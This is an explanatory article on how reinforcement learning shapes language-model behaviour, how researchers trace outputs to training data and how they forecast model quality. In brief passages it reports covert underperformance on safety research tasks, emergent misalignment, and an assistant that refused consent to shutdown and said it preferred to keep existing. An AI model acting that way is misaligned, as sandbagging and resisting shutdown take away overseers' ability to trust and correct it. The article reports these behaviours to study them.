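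3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's spread (the standard deviation).
4. Gradient descent makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely, in proportion to the weight.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct answer differs from it by 0.75 and each wrong answer by −0.25. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4) = 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

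In the three-token example, suppose that "chair" earns a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and that the model answers "chair" once and "mat" three times. Averaged over these four answers, the update raises the score of "chair" by 0.43, lowers that of "mat" by 0.43 and leaves that of "floor" unchanged. The new probabilities are 0.46 for "mat", 0.36 for "floor" and 0.18 for "chair". "Floor" is just as wrong as "mat", but it has become more likely because the model didn't happen to produce it this time.

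In 66% of groups of four, this model would never answer "chair". Every score would then be zero, so every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that this happens most often on the hardest problems, which a developer would most like the model to learn from. Olmo 3's developers discard groups with identical scores.

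In a longer answer, every token gets the same weight. If a solution contains a mistake and later corrects it, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

Dividing by the spread can make a slight preference in the scoring push the model as hard as the difference between right and wrong. Scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same weights as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Without division, the weights would be 0.015 and −0.005 for the first set and 0.75 and −0.25 for the second. Division also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, which is why Ettinger and colleagues left it out of Olmo 3's training.

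### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward of this kind. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words much more often.

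ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference, but they did not mention goblins.

OpenAI then used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI hasn't said which update rule it used. If the rule divided by the spread of the scores, even a tiny bonus for mentioning a goblin could have had a large effect when the answers would otherwise have scored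 about the same.

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. This could happen because the model uses the same parameters with and without the instructions. Suppose "goblin" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 with the Nerdy instructions and 1 in 100,000 without them. If training raises the token's score by 0.7 in both cases, both probabilities roughly double. Such spillover can affect behaviour as well as word choice. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in other situations.

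The habit spread further because developers often fine-tune models on answers that earlier models wrote. The reward had made mentions of goblins more common in those answers, so fine-tuning taught the next model to mention them in ordinary conversation. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and excessive mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

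OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in its Codex instructions not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction.

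The comparison of rewards is strong evidence for where the habit came from. The evidence for how it spread is weaker, because OpenAI reports no test in which it retrained a model without the reward or without the reused answers. Anyone could have run the same comparison before training, but only if they had thought to check for goblins. Such investigations don't always succeed. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported another unwanted behaviour that grew during reinforcement learning, but did not find its exact cause.

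### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

The model could already produce the word "goblin", and the reward only made the word more common. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than make existing behaviour more likely. If it doesn't, sampling the pretrained model many times would show in advance what the trained model could do.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of tries will usually look incapable of solving it if tested once, but it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

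Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its reinforcement-trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. Six variants of the training algorithm gave similar results.

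Training can raise a model's average success rate while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of tries, and training raises the rate to 80% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. The average chance of solving a problem in one try (pass@1) rises from 1% to 40%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) falls from 92% to 50%.

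Lucky guesses could inflate the pretrained model's score at 256 tries, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. On a school mathematics test, it solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The pretrained model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did raise the whole pass@k curve, as expected, since those solutions come from outside the model.

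Yue and colleagues suggested that tasks with many rounds of action and feedback might give different results. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of pretrained and finished models on three sets of such tasks and mostly found the same pattern. With Google's Gemma 4 31B on simulated online shopping, the pretrained model failed all 128 tries on 12% of tasks, and the finished model did so on 44%. The finished model solved 26% of the tasks on every try, while the pretrained model solved none that reliably. The comparison is imperfect because the developers of these models don't fully disclose how they trained them, and because the pretrained models got a more forgiving interface for using tools, without which they did much worse.

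Reinforcement training may need to change only a small share of a model's tokens to improve its results. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took a pretrained model that solved 10.0% of competition problems per try and a reinforcement-trained version that solved 19.3%. They let the pretrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the pretrained model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of it alone. Most of the benefit came from later choices, which simple rules such as inserting "Wait" did not reproduce.

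*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. The problems used modular arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10. Some asked for the result of a series of steps, which suits working forwards. For example, starting at 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, then applied reinforcement learning with longer problems. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward copies and 50% for the backward ones, and none of these copies invented the method it hadn't been shown. The mixed copies reached at least 95%, because they learned which method suited which problem.

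### The strongest replies

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give the clearest example of an ability that was practically absent before further training. They designed puzzles in which a model must write a program, in an invented language, to sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. Their starting model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each, so its average chance of success per try was probably below 0.03%.

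Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because every group of tries scored zero. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This got the model to complete a puzzle occasionally, in less than 1% of tries. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate changed little for about 450 updates, then climbed steeply until the model could solve all the test puzzles. A forecast based on 128 tries of the starting model would have been completely wrong. In separate tests with simulated bouncing balls, the trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

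In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on those. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 both on these and on problems with 15 to 20. The researchers counted a solution only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

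They also varied how much of the pretraining text used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was 0.1% or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to that setting, but 1% was enough for it to succeed even on the hardest problems. These models had only 100 million parameters, but the result could explain the conflicting findings. Ordinary mathematics and programming are common in pretraining data, so a pretrained model can already solve many such problems on some attempts, and reinforcement learning has less to add.

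Evidence from tasks that involve searching for information supports the same conclusion, but more weakly than it appears to. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. Within 64 tries per question, the starting model solved 77 of 100 questions and the reinforcement-trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. If training had no effect and each of those six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence of a difference between reinforcement training and fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned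 model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such gains come mainly from learning to recover from errors. The trained models beat the starting models at every number of tries tested. But when both were given the same situation halfway through a task, the trained model chose the better next step only 47% of the time in programming and 43% in a navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better in about two thirds of cases and went on to finish more tasks (38.5% against 22.9% in programming). The advantage shrank or disappeared when few steps were allowed, because there was no time to recover. A test that stops an agent early may therefore miss most of what the training changed.

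Developers can also combine training on chosen answers with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave their models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what each model could solve, then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied part of the solution, the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

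Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to the dispute depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it can carry out every step but has not learned to combine them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, provided that it produces some complete solutions to reward during training. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every step still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution, and a modest number of worked examples combining the steps fixed this.

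This account fits most of the evidence, and it gives a forecaster two things to measure before training: how often the model solves the whole task, and how reliably it performs each part. But it doesn't explain when a model will learn to combine the parts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 (3 × 5 + 7). The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and to use expressions with a structure they hadn't seen. However, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

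### Can a model only repeat the past?

A model fitted to past data can do more than repeat it. The small network that learned modular addition correctly answered thousands of sums missing from its training data. Serious defenders of the broader sceptical view, that such models can only repeat the past, mean that models recombine and extend familiar patterns but fail when a task requires something truly different. Two results support them. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on problems that need a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases after reinforcement learning, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models failed to discover a second method.

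Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, try to turn the claim into a definition. According to this November paper, a task lies beyond a model's novelty horizon if it meets any of three conditions:

- It requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the data don't contain.
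- It requires information from after the data end.

To test this, the researchers measured a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage, and had a language model write two scripts to generate the same measurements, one based on a few basic values and the other on the full experimental procedure. Both scripts gave unrealistic data. In a real experiment, voltage and current each have separate measurement noise, so the resistance calculated from them deviates slightly from the expected value. The deviation was about 0.006 ohms in the real measurements but only about 10⁻¹⁶ ohms in the generated data, which is just rounding error. The script based on the full procedure also generated only voltages below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes to take effect.

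This is a good reason not to accept a model's invented measurements as data, but it is weak evidence for a general limit. It covers only one circuit, and a physicist who had never measured that circuit couldn't have supplied its noise either.

The definition has problems too. The third condition is sound for facts about the world, since a model can't know who won a later election unless somebody tells it. The first condition is far too broad. If texts are represented as lists of zeros and ones, each text is a corner of a many-dimensional cube. No corner is an average of other corners, so every text that isn't in the training data lies outside the convex hull, even a trivial rewording of a training text. One could measure the hull in the model's internal numbers instead, but then nobody could locate the horizon without first studying what training had produced.

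Two mathematical results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strict limit. The first concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a square grid have 12 such pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum for n points grows only barely faster than n, more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

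The second result settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. An internal Anthropic model constructed an operator with no such subspace. The company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

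Nobody had found either answer before, so no training text contained them. The proofs probably combine known techniques, as a defender of the limit could argue, but so do most proofs by people. If a model can settle decades-old problems by combining known techniques, the limit doesn't restrict discovery much. The two results don't decide the dispute about reinforcement learning, because nobody has shown how often the same models would have found these proofs without it.

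### What fitting, search and checking contribute

A model can write a correct solution that occurs nowhere in its data, because the data only has to teach it which steps tend to work in similar situations. Suppose the solution is 50 tokens long. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce it about once in 10²³⁵ tries. If training on existing mathematics raises the probability of the right token to 0.9 at each position, the model writes the whole solution in 0.5% of tries.

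Search can make up for a low chance of success per try. If each try has a 0.5% chance of being correct, a thousand tries will include at least one correct solution more than 99% of the time. But search can't replace fitting, because at odds of one in 10²³⁵, even a trillion tries would almost certainly all fail.

About 995 of those thousand tries are wrong, so one picked at random has only a 0.5% chance of being right. Checking identifies the correct ones, which adds information that neither the old data nor the model's probabilities contained. Reinforcement learning also uses the results to change the parameters, which makes later searches shorter. A model trained this way is therefore no longer fitted only to past text.

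Mathematics suits this combination because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The model in the diode experiment had no measurements to check its numbers against, so more tries would only have produced more invented data. When answers can be checked reliably, testing a model with one try per problem can badly underestimate what people will achieve with it, because they can run it thousands of times and keep only the answers that pass.

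## Tracing a behaviour back to the training data

When a model behaves unexpectedly, developers want to know which training examples are responsible. OpenAI found the source of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins by comparing rewards, but only because somebody had already noticed the word. Data attribution is a more general approach that estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output or behaviour. The ideal test is to remove an example, repeat the training and compare the two models. Doing this for every example would take too much computation, so researchers approximate it with methods that need less.

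### Why the ideal test is unaffordable

OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained on 3.2 billion documents. Testing each document separately would take 3.2 billion training runs, and each run would cost millions of dollars for a model of this size.

Randomness in training also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single document. Removing one document usually changes very little, while changing the random seed alone can change the answers to more than a third of test questions. Researchers can average over many seeds to see how a document affects a typical model trained this way, or fix the seed and the data order to see how it affected one particular model.

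Removing documents one at a time can also give the wrong answer. If ten documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them may not stop the model from learning it, even though removing all ten would.

A method called datamodels needs fewer training runs. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the examples it was trained on. Each example's coefficient estimates its effect on that output. This still takes far too many runs for a large model, so most methods work from a single trained model.

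### Searching for matching text

The method that takes the least compute is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens for matches to an average answer of 458 tokens.

The search is fast because the tool uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other. In a single sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries, a search that halves the list each time would need only about 42 steps. The tool then works as follows:

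1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results. This favours long stretches and rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
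5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword score that gives more weight to rare words.

In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The tool found this calculation, including the result, 210, word for word in the data used after pretraining. The model may have memorised the step or learned a general method that gives the same result. Liu and colleagues warn that finding a match in a training document does not show that the document caused the output.

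Matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves only short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source near the top.

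### Comparing gradients

A document can affect an answer without sharing any of its words. Researchers can look for such effects using gradient similarity, which compares how training on the document and training on the answer would each change the model's parameters. If both would move the parameters in similar directions, training on the document should make the answer more likely.

The earlier model with two weights, trained on context A but not on context B, shows how this works. If both weights start at zero and the right answer is 1 in both contexts, the slopes of the loss are (−0.5, −0.5) for A and (−0.5, 0) for B. Multiplying the matching slopes and adding the products gives 0.25, so one step of size 1 on A should lower the loss on B by about that much. The actual fall is 0.22, from 0.69 to 0.47.

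This calculation covers a single update, and the slopes change during training, so a method called TracIn adds up the results from several checkpoints. Versions that need less compute use only the final model.

### The influence formula

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate where training would have ended up without an example. The predicted change in a quantity f after removing example z is

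change in f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

- N is the number of training examples. Each contributes 1/N of the average loss, so removing one takes away that share.
- ∇L(z) is the list of slopes of the loss on z, one per parameter. It shows how strongly z was pulling on each parameter.
- H is the curvature of the average loss, or how quickly its slopes change as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull into a distance. The same pull moves a parameter further where the loss is flatter.
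- ∇f shows how f, such as the loss on a particular answer, changes with each parameter.

Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of ½(x − θ)² for each value x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 4. There, the slope of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. If f is θ itself, its slope is also 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing 10 would change θ by ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The actual result is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

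The error arises because the formula uses a constant rate of change. If the value 10 has weight w, the mean is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). Near full weight, the mean falls at a rate of 1.5 as w decreases, and the formula uses this rate all the way to zero. But as w decreases, the other three values make up more of the total and the mean falls faster, reaching a rate of 2.67 at w = 0. The exact change is −6/3, while the formula gives −6/4. When removing one example from a billion, dividing by N instead of N − 1 makes almost no difference, but the error becomes significant again when someone removes a large share of the data at once.

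### Which assumptions large networks break

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss. Developers of large models usually stop before that, so further training on the remaining data would have changed the parameters anyway.

The formula also assumes that the loss has only one lowest point. In the model with two weights, training on A constrained only their sum. The loss was flat along their difference, so its curvature in that direction was zero and H had no inverse. Large networks have many flat directions, and some in which the loss curves downwards.

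The usual remedy is to replace H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it measures. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) write in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the result describes a small adjustment to the finished model that keeps its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. They therefore expect it to miss larger changes in training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

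The size of H is also a problem. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. An approximation called K-FAC treats each layer separately and describes the curvature for each table of parameters with two tables much smaller than the corresponding part of H. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters, this reduces the number of entries from 2.8 × 10¹⁴ to about 34 million.

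### Early results from large models

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 training passages with the highest influence scores all shared short strings of tokens with this answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing" without a bishop. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

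In larger models, the high-scoring passages thus matched more on meaning, but scores still depended on word order. A passage scored highly only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For a question about France with the answer "Paris", a sentence that mentions Paris before France would have almost no influence.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematics questions in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring every pretraining document for its influence on the answer to one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 highest-scoring documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with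 the larger. For mathematics questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

The top documents for mathematics often explained the method instead. For questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents always included one that gave the procedure in code or equations. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. This suggests that the models learned a procedure rather than looking up answers.

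The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, so the most influential documents may not have been in it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results for mathematics, partly because the sample contained answers to many individual steps, and these did not score highly. They also ran a retraining check, but only on fine-tuning data, where removing the highest-scoring examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Neither study retrained a model without the pretraining documents it had identified.

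### Testing influence scores against known causes

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the first systematic test of this kind for pretraining, published in November. They chose a property of the text, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and followed three steps:

1. Remove every sentence with the property from a copy of the training data.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on the reduced copy. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
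3. Compute influence scores for those questions in the first model and check whether the removed sentences rank highly.

The models were GPT-2-style, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, removal mostly worked as intended. In the largest model, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Facts were harder to remove. Accuracy on facts that the data supported fell by less than 4 points, and only 52 facts from a mixed corpus and 261 from Wikipedia met the condition in step 2. Some of these may have met it by chance, because the researchers trained each model only once.

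They compared K-FAC with two methods that need less computation. GradSim measures gradient similarity without correcting for curvature, and TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients. To isolate the property, they scored each sentence by its influence on the correct version of a test item minus its influence on an incorrect version. The table covers the models trained on the most data. It gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the removed property, for the best influence method and for a BM25 keyword search.

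| Removed property | Best influence method | Share of top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | K-FAC | up to 86% | lower |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | K-FAC | up to 51% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | K-FAC | up to 51% | about the same |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | K-FAC | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | TrackStar | up to 35% | lower |
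| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | up to 26% | lower |

GradSim was consistently the weakest. The keyword search was perfect for "himself" because the word identifies the construction. It did poorly on facts partly because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only the difference between the two countries, so any sentence about France scores well. When the researchers used only the correct statement, the keyword search did much better.

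Most of the other high-scoring sentences for grammar were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to prefer "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top results mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence with only one name may affect the model by making "Paris" more likely in general, but it doesn't contain the fact. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top results. Most of them mentioned a correct name, so they overlap with the other two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their correction for the size of the gradients, which gives extra weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

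Influence scores are therefore useful for finding candidates, but in most of these settings about half or more of the top ten lacked the property the researchers knew was responsible. The models were also small, and results may differ for larger ones.

### Differentiating through the whole run

A more exact method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), does not assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. It treats the training run as one calculation that takes a weight for each training example as input. With the seed and data order fixed, it backpropagates from the model's loss on one question through every update to find how a small change in each example's weight would have changed that loss.

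In a run with two updates, let θ start at 0, with a step size of 0.5 and the same loss as before. An update on the value 10 moves θ to 5, and an update on the value 2 then moves it to 3.5. The second update halves the distance between θ and 2, so it also halves the effect of the first. The value 10 therefore contributed 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the final result. Without it, θ would have ended at 1, which is exactly 2.5 lower. In longer runs, the effects are not exactly proportional to the weights, so the prediction is an approximation.

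Working backwards through training requires the model's state at every update, which is too much to store. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save only some states and recompute the rest when needed. For a million updates, this would typically mean keeping roughly 300 states at a time and doing about four times the computation of the original run.

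To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of examples, retrained the model and compared the order of the predicted losses with that of the actual losses. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for a small image network, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Google's language model Gemma 2B, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, for the same reason that the influence formula misjudged the mean.

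For each question, these near-exact predictions cost three to five times as much as training the model, which would be $8 million to $14 million for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost when there are many questions. One backward pass can measure influence on a weighted combination of questions, and the paper's methods estimate the individual results from a limited number of such combinations. The paper tests these methods on a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

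MAGIC also needs a training run whose outcome changes smoothly when the data changes slightly. Engstrom and colleagues found that analysing ordinary training runs often gives infinite or unhelpful results, so researchers may have to modify the training procedure. One workaround is to start the analysis after a few hundred updates, but this leaves out the effect of data used before then.

### Full runs and short windows

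In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested whether MAGIC works while a model is learning a new skill from scratch. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that multiply and then add. The test used problems that add and then multiply, which the training data never contained.

The method failed on a full run of the smaller model. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards, which compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵² over 30,518 steps. The computer could not represent numbers that large, so 45% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the size of the gradient gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. With 12 retrained models per run, neither figure could be distinguished from chance.

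Short windows worked much better. The researchers took checkpoints of the larger model from before, during and after the period when it learned the skill, trained each for 100 more updates and analysed only those updates. The correlation with retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99. Gradient similarity from a single checkpoint had a correlation close to zero in the same kind of test. For the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 updates, although the batch size also changed.

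Short windows work, but they leave most of training unexplained. A hundred updates are about 0.1% of the larger model's run, and the scores can't measure what earlier data contributed.

The scores also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or update rule, the rankings of the same blocks of text were almost unrelated between runs, with correlations of at most 0.09. But the same kinds of data mattered across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were two to three times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall.

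Deleting whole kinds of data confirmed part of this. The researchers started from a checkpoint where the skill was just appearing, removed an eighth of the data, and continued training, using three seeds for each kind of removal. When they removed data at random, the model solved an average of 148 of 200 test problems. It solved none without the worked examples and 126 without the arithmetic facts. A developer could use this result to plan the next model, but could not do so with a ranking of individual documents from one run.

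### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Did this wording appear in the training data? | Text matching | Misses reworded sources |
| Which documents are worth reading? | K-FAC or TrackStar, together with keyword search | Mixes causes with merely related text |
| What did these examples do in a short stretch of training? | MAGIC, checked by retraining | Applies to one run, and costs several trainings per question |
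| Does this kind of data produce the behaviour? | Removing all of it and retraining | Requires new training runs |

All of these methods require the training data, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. Retraining a smaller model, or repeating only the last stage of training, takes less compute, but developers then have to assume that fully retraining the original model would give the same result.

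### Telling a cause from a shared phrase

A high influence score may reflect the behaviour under investigation or only words that accompany it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) discuss how Coalson and colleagues used these scores to look for the source of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text.

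The document scores had mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated unusual tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the influence on non-toxic text and looked for places where high-scoring tokens occurred close together. This identified about 2% of tokens, and penalising them during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

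The first check is to score the training documents against a control that shares the wording but not the behaviour. If a document scores just as highly for the control, the shared wording is the more likely explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues used their incorrect sentences as the control, and the scores for "himself" and "anymore" were not useful without it. Ruis and colleagues used questions that looked like their mathematics problems but needed no reasoning, and the pattern they had found mostly disappeared.

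The second check is to remove the suspected examples, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with those from removing the same amount of other data at random. The random removal should leave a similar mix of other data to the targeted one. When Lee and colleagues removed web text, their model solved 15 more problems than after random removal, but the share of arithmetic in the training data had also risen from 50% to 57%.

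Lee and colleagues' result is clear, but it has more than one possible explanation. The worked examples they removed may have mattered because they taught arithmetic or because they were the only data in the same format as the test. Format had a large effect on these models, which solved up to 99% of problems in a familiar notation but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. Retraining with the same worked solutions in a different layout would help to separate the two explanations.

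## Forecasting loss and skills before training

Data attribution starts from a finished model, but developers also want to know how good a model will be before they pay to train it. They can forecast its loss fairly well by training much smaller models and extending the trend. Forecasting its skills is harder, because a small, steady fall in loss can bring a large change in a particular skill.

### Extending a curve from small models

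The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Train a series of small models with the same design and the same kind of data, and record each model's loss.
2. Fit a curve that gives the loss from the model's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation.
3. Read off the curve's value for the large model.

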